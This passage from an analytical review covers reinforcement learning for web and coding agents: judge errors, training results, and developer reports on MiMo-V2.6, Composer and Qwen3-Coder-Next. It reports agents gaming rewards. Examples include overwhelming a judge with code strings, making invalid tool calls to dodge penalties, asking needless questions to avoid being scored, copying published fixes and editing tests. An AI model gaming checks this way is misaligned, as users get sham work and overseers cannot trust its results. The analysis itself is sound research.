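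*WEBSERV* prevents this by giving each attempt its own copy of the server. Each copy stores only what has changed, so it takes 28 MiB instead of 6.78 GiB and starts in 1.8 seconds instead of 9.0. More than 200 copies can run on one machine. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these servers, and reinforcement learning raised its score on 110 WebArena-Lite tasks from 54.1% to 57.3%, a gain of three or four tasks. The run shows that isolation is practical. It does not measure how much damage sharing does, because the team did not repeat the training on a shared server.

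Nobody can copy a live shop's servers in this way, and the success of attempts on a live site also depends on how much automated traffic the site allows. If some attempts cause the site to block the trainer's address, others can fail even when the agent acts correctly. The WEBSERV team, mostly at Amazon and Northeastern University, ran no large experiments on live commercial sites because the sites' terms of service restrict automated use.

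### How a judge's mistake becomes training signal

One task in *OpenWebRL* asks for the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The agent left the search location set to Quincy, Washington, filtered the results and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away. The answer looks complete, so the judge had to notice the location in the screenshots to reject it.

Suppose the judge had accepted the wrong answer and the agent's other four attempts had failed. OpenWebRL uses GRPO with groups of five and discards any group whose rewards are all equal, so this group would have had no effect if the judge had rejected the answer. With one false success, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.00.

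| Five attempts | Advantages with correct judging | Advantages with the error |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, and the judge accepts one | None, group discarded | Accepted failure +2.00, others −0.50 |
| One succeeds, and the judge also accepts a failure | Success +2.00, failures −0.50 | Both accepted attempts +1.22, others −0.82 |
| One succeeds, but the judge accepts only a failure | Success +2.00, failures −0.50 | Accepted failure +2.00, success and others −0.50 |

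Even if a judge wrongly accepts only 10% of failed attempts, 41% of groups of five failed attempts will contain at least one marked as a success (1 − 0.9^5). On tasks the agent almost never completes, most of what it learns would then come from the judge's errors.

Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but an error that favours a particular habit makes that habit more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls a wrong response that earns a reward a hack. If the judge never rejects a correct response, then

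acceptance rate = success rate + hack rate

Training can raise the judge's acceptance rate either because the agent succeeds more often or because the judge wrongly accepts more failures. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, an agent learned to include complicated strings of code that overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept failures. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

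### WebGym and websites the agent had not practised on

Bai and colleagues combined ten existing collections into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. GPT-4o broke each task into separate facts for a judge to check, and the number of facts defines the task's difficulty. About 80% of the tasks are easy, with one to three facts.

The starting model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that reads both images and text. The team trained it with a simple form of REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. For each attempt, training maximises

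R × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here R is the reward, 1 or 0, and each p is the probability the model gives to one of the T actions it took. A failed attempt contributes nothing, so the model learns only by imitating its own successes. A failure that the judge marks as a success therefore affects training as much as a real success, while the model learns nothing from a success that the judge misses. Under GRPO, a missed success can get a negative advantage, as in the last row of the table.

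The test set has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and the team removed every training task associated with those sites. Practice on a site's own tasks therefore can't explain the gain, though it could for agents tested on WebArena-Lite. But the agent can go to any web address, so it may have visited some test sites while training on other tasks. The test tasks also come from the same collections as the training tasks, so the agent has trained on similar types of request.

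The rise from 26.2% to 42.9% amounts to about 195 more completed tasks, far more than sampling error could produce. The gain is slightly inflated because the team reports the highest score each run reached on the test set. GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the same tasks, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a random 300 of them. Neither model had trained on WebGym, and both selected page elements by numbered labels because they couldn't give accurate coordinates.

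### What breadth, difficulty and episode length contributed

The team changed the training in several ways and recorded the peak test score each time. The limits are the maximum number of steps for easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Training tasks | Step limits | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly medium and hard, half the subject areas removed | 15, 30, 45 | 31.0% |
| Mostly medium and hard | 15, 30, 45 | 34.5% |
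| Medium only | 15, 30, 45 | 35.0% |
| Easy only | 15, 30, 45 | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | 15, 30, 45 | 38.2% |
| Random sample of all tasks | 10, 20, 30 | 42.9% |

Removing half the subject areas lowered performance by 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced variety rather than repetition, because about 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only 36,000 attempts. That argument is weaker for the hard tasks, which made up 30% of attempts in both runs, or about 10,800. Judging by its mix of difficulties, the full collection contains only about 9,400 hard tasks, and a proportional cut would leave about 5,000. The narrower run therefore probably repeated each hard task about twice as often. The team blames repeated hard tasks for a decline late in the full run, so repetition could account for part of the 3.5-point drop.

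Easy tasks alone worked better than medium tasks alone, probably because they cover many more websites. Adding some harder tasks through random sampling raised the peak score by another 1.3 points, but each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so this gain may be noise.

The shorter step limits brought the largest gain, 4.7 points, and the agent improved on hard tasks too. Because the model is trained to imitate its successful attempts, a long limit lets it learn from attempts that took unnecessary steps before reaching the answer. Under a short limit, those attempts fail and are left out of training. This explanation fits the method well, but the comparison used only one run with each set of limits.

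### OpenWebRL and a smaller set of tasks

*OpenWebRL* took its tasks from WebGym's collection. It removed near-duplicates, tasks that overlap with its test benchmarks, and tasks on unstable or obscure sites, which left about 2,200 for reinforcement learning. It first trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking to imitate 412 successful attempts by a 235-billion-parameter model of the same family. It then trained the model with GRPO in live browsers, for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps and 50 rounds with a limit of 30.

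| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Larger model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 595 | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% | 66.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepShop | 150 | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 13.9 to 20.0 points on each benchmark, and the small agent then scored higher than the model it had imitated. Its lead is only ten tasks on Online-Mind2Web but is clearer on WebVoyager.

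The benchmarks don't show that the agent can handle unfamiliar websites. Even with overlapping tasks removed, the agent could still practise other tasks on the same sites. This is especially likely for WebVoyager, which covers 15 popular sites, because the demonstrations came from a task collection that also focuses on popular sites. WebGym is therefore the stronger test of new websites, while OpenWebRL shows a larger gain on new tasks whose sites may be familiar.

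The warm start helped most on the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, where reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after imitation but only 2.3 points without it. However, a model that began with 1,900 demonstrations stopped improving sooner and ended with a lower score than the one that began with 412, though the larger set was also less carefully selected.

The agent also depended on its text memory. Removing its earlier reasoning from the context lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 23.7 points, and removing the browser's messages lowered it by 8.0. Keeping a second screenshot did not consistently help and increased training time from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. In WebGym, asking the agent to keep written notes raised the peak score from 31.5% to 34.5%.

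In this study, a ten-step limit throughout training led to a lower score on Online-Mind2Web (60.7%) than a limit of 15 steps (65.0%) or 30 steps (65.4%). This doesn't necessarily conflict with WebGym's result, because WebGym applied its ten-step limit only to easy tasks and allowed 30 steps for hard ones.

The two studies' results conflict more seriously on learning only from successes. *OpenWebRL* reports that this method lowered the success rate to below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50% from the same warm start. (These rates exclude tasks that failed for technical reasons and come from a different test set-up than the benchmark table.) The method may have worked for WebGym because most of its attempts were at new tasks, whereas OpenWebRL's main GRPO run made about 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. An agent that keeps imitating its successes on a small set of tasks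 can easily overfit to them. But the OpenWebRL comparison also changed which groups of attempts went into each update, so it does not isolate the effect of learning from failures.

### How reliable were the judges?

WebGym used GPT-4o to judge attempts. To accept one, GPT-4o has to find every required fact in the screenshots and check that the agent's answer contains no unsupported claims. One task asked the agent to list the foods that a diet excludes and give the reason for excluding each. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. GPT-4o accepted the answer when it saw only the task description, but rejected it, as a human reviewer did, when it had the list of required facts. On 80 attempts that people had labelled, providing these lists made GPT-4o more accurate overall but also made it reject more real successes. That trade is reasonable because the training method ignores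 failures, so a wrongly rejected success is left out of training rather than penalized.

OpenWebRL used GPT-4.1 for the training reward but GPT-4o or o4-mini for the benchmark scores, so an agent that had merely learned what GPT-4.1 accepts would be less likely to score well. The team also tried a poor judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, for the training reward. The reward rose higher than with GPT-4.1, but the success rate in testing was much lower, which is direct evidence that judge errors can misdirect training on live websites.

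A better small judge avoided the problem. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's judgements. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.4% for one trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how often either was right. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts labelled by people, 27% of the attempts the small judge accepted were failures. Those attempts came from other agents and lacked the browser messages the judge normally receives, so it may do better on OpenWebRL's own attempts.

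Human labels can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and concluded that eight had not succeeded. It also found that the judges built into three benchmarks accepted more than 20% of the attempts that its own verifier marked as failures. WebVoyager's GPT-4o judge accepted the largest share.

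A judge that wrongly accepts a constant share of failures inflates scores but understates gains. If it accepts every success and 20% of failures, a real improvement from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 44% to 60%. If the share of failures it accepts grows during training, however, it can create a false gain. When that share doubles to 40% and the real success rate stays at 30%, the score rises from 44% to 58%. Having people label test attempts from before and after training would reveal such a change, but neither study did this.

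Judge errors inflate pass@k more than single-attempt scores, because each extra attempt is another chance for a false success. With the same 20% error rate, four failed attempts would yield at least one false success 59% of the time. OpenWebRL's pass@4 of over 90% on all three benchmarks is therefore less reliable than its single-attempt scores.

A judge can be a better source of reward than scoring rules, but this depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues trained agents on desktop and browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark with its own scoring rules, and used those rules to test every agent. Agents rewarded by the researchers' judge scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents rewarded by the rules. When Qwen3-VL-8B was the agent, training it with two other judges led to scores 4.5 to 5.0 points lower than training it with the rules.

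### More efficient, more persistent or better at clicking?

The clearest measured change was shorter episodes. Over the first 80 rounds, the *OpenWebRL* agent's average steps per episode on Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 to 8.9, and its average text per episode fell from 10,900 tokens to 7,900. The reward encouraged this indirectly, since an attempt that did not finish within 15 steps got 0. Fewer steps do not necessarily mean fewer clicks, because the agent can put several actions into one step, such as clicking a search box, typing and pressing Enter.

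The evidence for persistence is weaker. The team searched the agent's reasoning for phrases associated with four habits, including summarising earlier attempts, diagnosing a block and planning to try something else. The share of steps that summarised earlier attempts rose from 14.5% to 21.4%, and the share that diagnosed a block rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. But episodes became much shorter, so the agent did both about as often per episode as before. Multiplying the shares by the average number of steps gives about 2.0 summaries per episode before training and 1.9 after, and about 2.0 diagnoses before and 2.1 after. The average summary step did get longer, from 332 tokens to 542.

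In WebGym, the untrained model often repeated an action that had no effect on the page. Bai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning greatly reduced how often consecutive screenshots were identical. They then stopped training on steps that left the screenshot unchanged, even in successful attempts, which raised the peak score from 33.0% to 34.5%. Fewer identical screenshots could mean that the agent clicked more accurately or that it changed its approach sooner after a bad click.

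Neither study measured click accuracy separately. The OpenWebRL team read 100 failed attempts by trained agents and attributed 51 to blocked or broken websites, 27 to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13 to misreading the page or clicking the wrong thing. The remaining nine came from unclear tasks or judge errors. The team did not review the untrained model's failures in the same way. Asking the model to click named elements on a fixed set of screenshots, before and after training, would show how much of the improvement came from more accurate clicking.

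## What developers report about their own coding models

The largest model in the training runs described so far has 72 billion parameters. Some companies that build coding agents train models more than ten times that size and publish technical reports on them. The electronics company Xiaomi, the coding-tool company Cursor and Alibaba's Qwen team describe in some detail how their agents' behavior changed during training.

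Xiaomi and Qwen both found that attempts grew longer during training, although neither rewarded extra length. Most of the other good habits in the three reports, such as making several tool calls at once or writing small patches, were trained with their own reward or penalty, so they did not come from rewarding task success alone.

These reports call for more caution than the academic ones because each company chooses what to publish about a product it wants people to use, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the largest runs. The companies also seldom do a second training run for comparison to support a claim about an agent's behavior, though Xiaomi did when it tested one of its graders.

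### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. After a short round of imitation training, Xiaomi trained both with GRPO. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts total about 750,000 attempts, compared with 102,000 for DeepSWE. Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

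Programming made up 68% of the training tasks. The rest covered visual design, general tool use, cybersecurity and work with long contexts. The programming tasks came from GitHub, public collections, existing code, written specifications and requests Xiaomi's employees made in their own work. To check the tests, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times, and a second agent judged whether each patch met the specification. If the second agent's verdict differed from the test result, the task went back for review. This check is meant to catch loose tests like those Liu and colleagues found.

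Xiaomi measured progress on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks from a different group than Together AI's agent of the same name. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%. Xiaomi's previous Pro model had scored 19.0%, so the new Pro was already 39.4 points ahead before reinforcement learning, which added another 14.2. The training before reinforcement learning included recorded agent attempts at coding and research tasks, so the model may have learned some of its ways of working by imitation.

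After the main run, Xiaomi trained the models further, using several specialised models as teachers. The table compares some of the final scores with those of two leading commercial models.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming tasks | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its compiled form | 12.5 | 26.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
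| AutomationBench | Work across several business applications | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex command-line tasks | 1.5 | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit software vulnerabilities | 16.6 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Xiaomi says its results are comparable to those of frontier models. That is true on DeepSWE v1.1 and AutomationBench, but Pro scores 14 points below Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and more than 20 points below both rivals on ExploitBench.

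Xiaomi released a 9-billion-parameter model, about 7,000 training tasks and the training software, so outsiders can check a smaller version of the work. Xiaomi started with Qwen3.5-9B and first trained it to imitate data from Xiaomi's own models. Imitation raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.0% to 61.1%, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then raised it to 66.2%. On an internal coding benchmark that resembles the training tasks, imitation produced the larger gain, from 19.5% to 51.6%, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 59.9%. Which method seems to matter more can therefore depend on the test, even for the same model.

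### What Xiaomi rewarded besides passing tests

A test suite gives the same reward to a neat repair and a clumsy one. Xiaomi added two kinds of grading to separate them. For some tasks that the model usually solves, an agent studied earlier attempts and wrote criteria for a good solution and for good working behaviour. During training, a grader scored each attempt against both:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

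The test result is 1 or 0, so a failed attempt still gets no reward. If two passing attempts both have a solution score of 0.9, but one has a behaviour score of 0.9 and the other 0.5, their rewards are 0.81 and 0.45. The behaviour criteria include gathering relevant evidence and checking the effects of code changes. This training directly rewards an agent for checking its work, so a rise in checking would not be emergent in the sense used for DeepSWE.

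For the remaining programming tasks, a grader compared all the attempts in a group and ranked those that passed. It looked for a suitable approach, precise execution, no unnecessary changes, no side effects and a style that matched the project. Xiaomi then moved some of the positive advantage from the worse successes to the better ones. For example, if four of eight attempts pass, each success starts with an advantage of +0.50 and each failure with −0.50. If the grader halves the weight of the two worse successes, they end with +0.33 each and the two better ones with +0.67 each, while the failures stay at −0.50.

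Xiaomi also penalised successful attempts that used many more tokens than other successes at the same task, but only when enough attempts at that task had succeeded. For example, if the maximum deduction were 0.5, reached at twice the reference length, a success 50% longer than the reference could earn 0.75 instead of 1. The penalty did not apply to hard tasks, so the agent was free to try long solutions there.

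Another rule gave the text of a malformed tool call no credit in a successful attempt, and a larger penalty than the rest of the text in a failed one.

### Training with and without the grader

Xiaomi trained Flash twice on programming tasks alone, once with the group ranking and once without. Without the ranking, the number of turns and tokens per attempt grew quickly. More attempts hit the length limit, and the model struggled to keep improving its pass rate on DeepSWE v1.1. With the ranking, the pass rate kept improving up to step 52, the number of turns stayed roughly level, and the token count grew slowly.

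This comparison is the best evidence in the three reports of how a test-based reward affects an agent's behavior, because both runs started from the same model. In the run without the ranking, the number of turns increased even though nothing rewarded extra turns. However, there was only one run of each kind. The grader also cancelled the reward for any attempt it caught copying an existing fix, so the ranking may not fully explain the steadier training.

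Xiaomi also reviewed the patches as a maintainer would. Models trained without the ranking increasingly added code for situations nobody had asked about, hid errors instead of reporting them, and loosened input checks. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Xiaomi doesn't give counts for these differences, so their size is unknown.

Hidden tests plausibly explain the bad habits, since an agent that can't see the tests may pass more often if it handles every case it can think of. The same pressure could also produce DeepSWE's attention to unusual inputs, which Together AI presented as a strength. The extra code for handling such inputs is useful only if they can really occur.

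The abstract of *MiMo-V2.6* says the grading steered the model towards shorter solutions. In the main run, though, total token counts generally rose along with the scores on DeepSWE v1.1, AutomationBench and a visual coding benchmark. Comparing the two Flash runs supports the narrower claim that grading slowed the growth in token counts.

### Cursor's rewards for style and speed

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own models, called Composer, to run the agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

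*Introducing Composer 2.5*, which Cursor released in May 2026, explains how the company trains Composer's behavior directly by correcting one bad step in a long attempt. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

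Cursor applied this method to coding style and communication as well as to tool errors. It says Composer 2.5 is better at long tasks, follows complex instructions more reliably and is more pleasant to work with. It also says existing benchmarks don't capture communication style or the amount of effort well. Readers have to rely on the company's own judgement of those qualities.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes the rewards in more detail. Both models began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For Composer 2, Cursor trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and good communication, and penalised poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

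It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, as do the 21 units from 99 to 120. Extra work therefore adds more to the penalty on a quick task than on a long one, where the agent may need hundreds of calls.

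Cursor credits this penalty with teaching the agent to make several tool calls in parallel. The explanation is reasonable, because an agent that reads four files in one turn rather than four turns receives a smaller penalty. If it is right, a reward for correct code alone might not have produced the habit. Cursor does not report how often the agent made parallel calls before and after training.

Two unwanted habits fit the definition of emergence better. During training, the agent began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor had not rewarded either habit, and it added new rewards where needed to correct such behaviour. The effort penalty could have encouraged the comments if it penalised thinking more than text inside an edit, though the report includes no test of this. The released model's behaviour therefore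 also reflects which habits Cursor noticed and chose to correct.

Composer 2 can also summarise its own work when its context fills up, then continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed to finish. Cursor reports fewer errors and much lower token use than with a separate prompt for summarising. Training could change what the summaries contain, but the model writes them because the harness requires it.

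### How much Composer 2 improved

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor built this benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. Its tasks have short, vague instructions and a median of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. CursorBench tasks are probably closer to daily work, but outsiders can't inspect them, and Composer 2 had trained in the same harness Cursor used for the test.

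The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of repair tasks in several programming languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0%, which would make the gain less than one point. None of these comparisons separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra training on code that came before it.

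Cursor also reports that both the average score and the best-of-K score (pass@k) rose during reinforcement learning. It interprets this as a sign that the model learned to reach more correct solutions, rather than only repeating known ones more reliably. Either explanation could account for the rise. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If training raises the success rate to 50% by making the same solution more common, that chance exceeds 99% without any new solution.

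### Learning from people who use the product

Most training tasks can imitate a computer well but not its user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on customers' reactions. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens from its use, and turns people's responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it on benchmarks such as CursorBench, and releases it again. One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

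Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response time fell by 10.3%. The test had a proper control group, unlike the evidence for most claims about commercial models. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, or say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

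The same training also produced two ways of avoiding bad rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training rule is enough to explain this, though Cursor describes it as deliberate. Training on a scored failure makes the actions in it less likely. Discarded examples had no such effect, so invalid calls could make up a growing share of the model's actions on difficult tasks. The problem ended when Cursor counted these examples as failures.

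DeepSWE's compact filtering, which drops attempts that run out of time, has the same weakness. In small trials for Composer 2, Cursor saw no benefit from removing overlong attempts, and it kept them in training.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a reply without edits could not be penalized for bad code. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Someone who read only a few of these conversations might have concluded that training had made the agent more careful. Some questions are useful, but this reward made asking the safer choice even when the request was clear. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

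Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people judge the work, and that each attempt to game the reward shows the company what to fix. They acknowledge that this depends on how well the reward reflects what people want. A user may keep an edit because its bug has not shown up yet, and most feedback arrives within an hour.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next and longer attempts

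The Qwen team reports in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during reinforcement learning on software repair. The team describes this as the emergence of a long-horizon coding ability, the ability to work through many dependent steps.

The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained it on successful attempts by a larger Qwen model in several harnesses. For the software-repair stage, the team rewarded completed tasks, reduced the reward for attempts that exceeded the turn limit, and penalised the text of malformed tool calls. The team therefore did not directly reward the growth in turns, and the turn-limit penalty discouraged very long attempts.

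The figure comes from a run in which Qwen kept agents from downloading the project's published fix from GitHub, as some had learned to do instead of finding the repair. Qwen blocked any tool call that combined a link to the project with a download command such as git or curl, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

Closing the shortcut could well lengthen attempts, since copying a fix takes fewer steps than finding one, but the report doesn't show that it did. It also charts a run without the block but gives no turn count for it, so attempts may have grown there too. Settling this would require turn counts from both runs at the same stage of training. Xiaomi's Flash run without the ranking shows that attempts can grow quickly under test-based training while the pass rate stalls. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of the ability Qwen describes.

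The 130-turn figure also comes from a specialised model. Qwen trained separate experts for software repair, web development, single-turn questions and use in different coding tools, then trained one model to reproduce the skills of all four. The released model may work differently from the repair expert.

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 83.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 69.6% for the general model Qwen3-Next. Qwen attributes this to transfer from reasoning about code. But the model had also been trained on trillions more tokens, including text from mathematics websites, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning for agents. On a benchmark of full-stack development in English, the coding model scored slightly lower than Qwen3-Next, 60.6% against 62.3%.

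Qwen also tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These tests show how much a score can depend on the harness. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46.0% of SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 32.4% in another. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.7% and 62.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual in two harnesses, close to Cursor's 65.1% and well below the 73.0% that Moonshot reports. Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by less than one point across three harnesses.

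### Behaviours that several developers report

The table separates habits that had their own reward or penalty from those that did not.

| Behaviour | Model | Separate reward or penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More turns per attempt | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, without ranking | None for extra turns | Measured against a second run |
| More turns per attempt | Qwen3-Coder-Next's repair expert | Penalty beyond the turn limit | Measured in one run |
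| Smaller patches | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with ranking | Higher rank for minimal changes | Described from an audit |
| Parallel tool calls | Composer 2 | Penalty for effort | Asserted |
| Reasoning in code comments | Composer 2 | None intended | Asserted |
| Questions instead of edits | Composer, trained on live use | None intended | Edit rate charted over time |

The most widely supported finding is that attempts get longer during training. Xiaomi and Qwen measured this, as did Together AI, Golubev and colleagues, and Song and colleagues in smaller runs. It probably happens because running one more test or opening one more file sometimes turns a failure into a success, and a reward for passing doesn't penalize the extra turn. The five groups' results are not fully independent, since they used similar algorithms and some of the same public tasks. Xiaomi and Qwen, for example, both took tasks from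 versions of a collection called SWE-rebench.

Whether agents learn to work longer also depends on limits and penalties. OpenWebRL's web agent learned to take fewer steps when it was limited to 15. With Xiaomi's ranking, the number of turns hardly changed. Coding agents therefore often learn to work longer when they are rewarded for passing tests under a generous limit, but developers can largely prevent this.

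All three developers had to train against faulty tool calls. Xiaomi and Qwen penalised the text of the bad call, while Cursor used both penalties and hints. Liu and colleagues had ended an attempt at its first invalid action. Developers therefore trained for reliable tool use deliberately, and the repeated need for such rules suggests that a reward for the final result is too weak to teach it.

The developers differ on how many harnesses to train in. Cursor used the one it sells. Qwen found that imitating attempts from one harness gave limited help in others, and it trained its model on many formats for tool calls. With the amount of data held constant, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats. Xiaomi used four simple harnesses for reinforcement learning and tested the model in three others, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average score on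 DeepSWE v1.1 in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so the agent had learned more than its training harnesses' commands. This result is useful because customers often run a model in software that its developer did not write.

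## Audits of how agents earned reward without doing the task

Agents trained by Qwen and Xiaomi copied published fixes instead of repairing the bugs themselves. Other training teams had the same problem, and some counted how often it happened. In one run, 43% of rewarded attempts used leaked copies of the finished code. An audit of finished commercial models found attempted shortcuts in 13.8% of episodes, but none of the detected shortcuts earned a reward.

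These counts show that coding agents take shortcuts when they find them. They are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning's role, because none of the reports gives how often the same model took a shortcut before and after training.

### Copied fixes, altered tests and faulty graders

Most repair tasks come from bugs that a public project has already fixed. The fix may be in the agent's copy of the project's history, in a newer release of the software, or in an online discussion of the bug. An agent that copies the fix submits correct code and rightly passes the tests, but the reward doesn't show that it copied the fix instead of working it out.

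*MiMo-V2.6* treats copying an existing fix as reward hacking because the task is to work out the repair from the bug report and the supplied code, and Xiaomi explicitly tells its agent not to retrieve existing solutions. In ordinary work, a programmer who finds a bug in an old version of a library should probably check whether a newer version has fixed it.

Changing the tests is more serious, since the code can then pass while the bug remains. An agent might delete a failing check or alter its expected result. This works only if the scoring program uses the agent's version of the test files.

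A faulty grader can give a false reward without any action by the agent. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that the scoring program applied the official fix in about 2.5% of the tasks inspected. If every attempt at such a task passes, the agent learns nothing from it under GRPO, so the fault inflates the average reward and wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent a bad habit.

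An unreliable grader does more harm. Du and colleagues also found graders that needed a network connection. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but the connection drops while the grader is scoring two of them, and those two get zero. The mean reward is then 0.75, and the two attempts get an advantage of −1.73 despite being correct. Like other random errors, these errors roughly cancel over many groups, whereas training reinforces copying every time it works.

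Some tasks are impossible from the start. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a training system from Microsoft and three universities, checked the 59,136 tasks in the SWE-smith collection and found that 18,033 had no problem description and 1,265 were missing their starting code. Such faults can make an agent look less skilled. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on the test tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of a fault in setting up the tasks, not because the agent had become worse. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests.

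### A judge that overlooked broken tool calls

Grader faults can also reward a particular habit when the agent isn't trying to cheat. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of task at once, including office work with email, calendars and documents. A language model supplied part of the reward for the office tasks and penalised malformed tool calls too lightly.

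At step 93 of training, the harness rejected 90 malformed calls over the 144 turns of one attempt, but the attempt still earned the full reward. Training reinforced the malformed calls along with the rest of each rewarded attempt. At step 95, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of the agent's turns. The reward then collapsed.

The team repaired the training in stages. It first deducted 0.1 from the reward for each format error and resumed from step 70, but performance degraded again at step 146. It then cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 and resumed from step 130, but the run collapsed at step 187. Finally, it ended an attempt with no reward at the first malformed call, much as Liu and colleagues had done in their coding runs, and resumed from step 170. Training remained stable until step 270. This last run lasted 100 steps without a collapse,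 compared with 76 and 57 steps for the previous two, which supports the last repair but doesn't rule out a later failure.

### How often agents took shortcuts during training

The table shows the measurements in the training reports. The figures from Du and colleagues are for agents before the team added its defences, while Xiaomi's figure is from its final run, after repeated clean-ups.

| Report | Shortcut | How often |
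|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Reading the project's history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Du and colleagues | Downloading the published fix | 1.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Using leaked copies of the finished code | 12.33% of all attempts, 42.84% of rewarded ones |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Confirmed reward hacking of any kind | Below 2% |
| He and colleagues | Reading the history or downloading the original code | Observed, no rate given |

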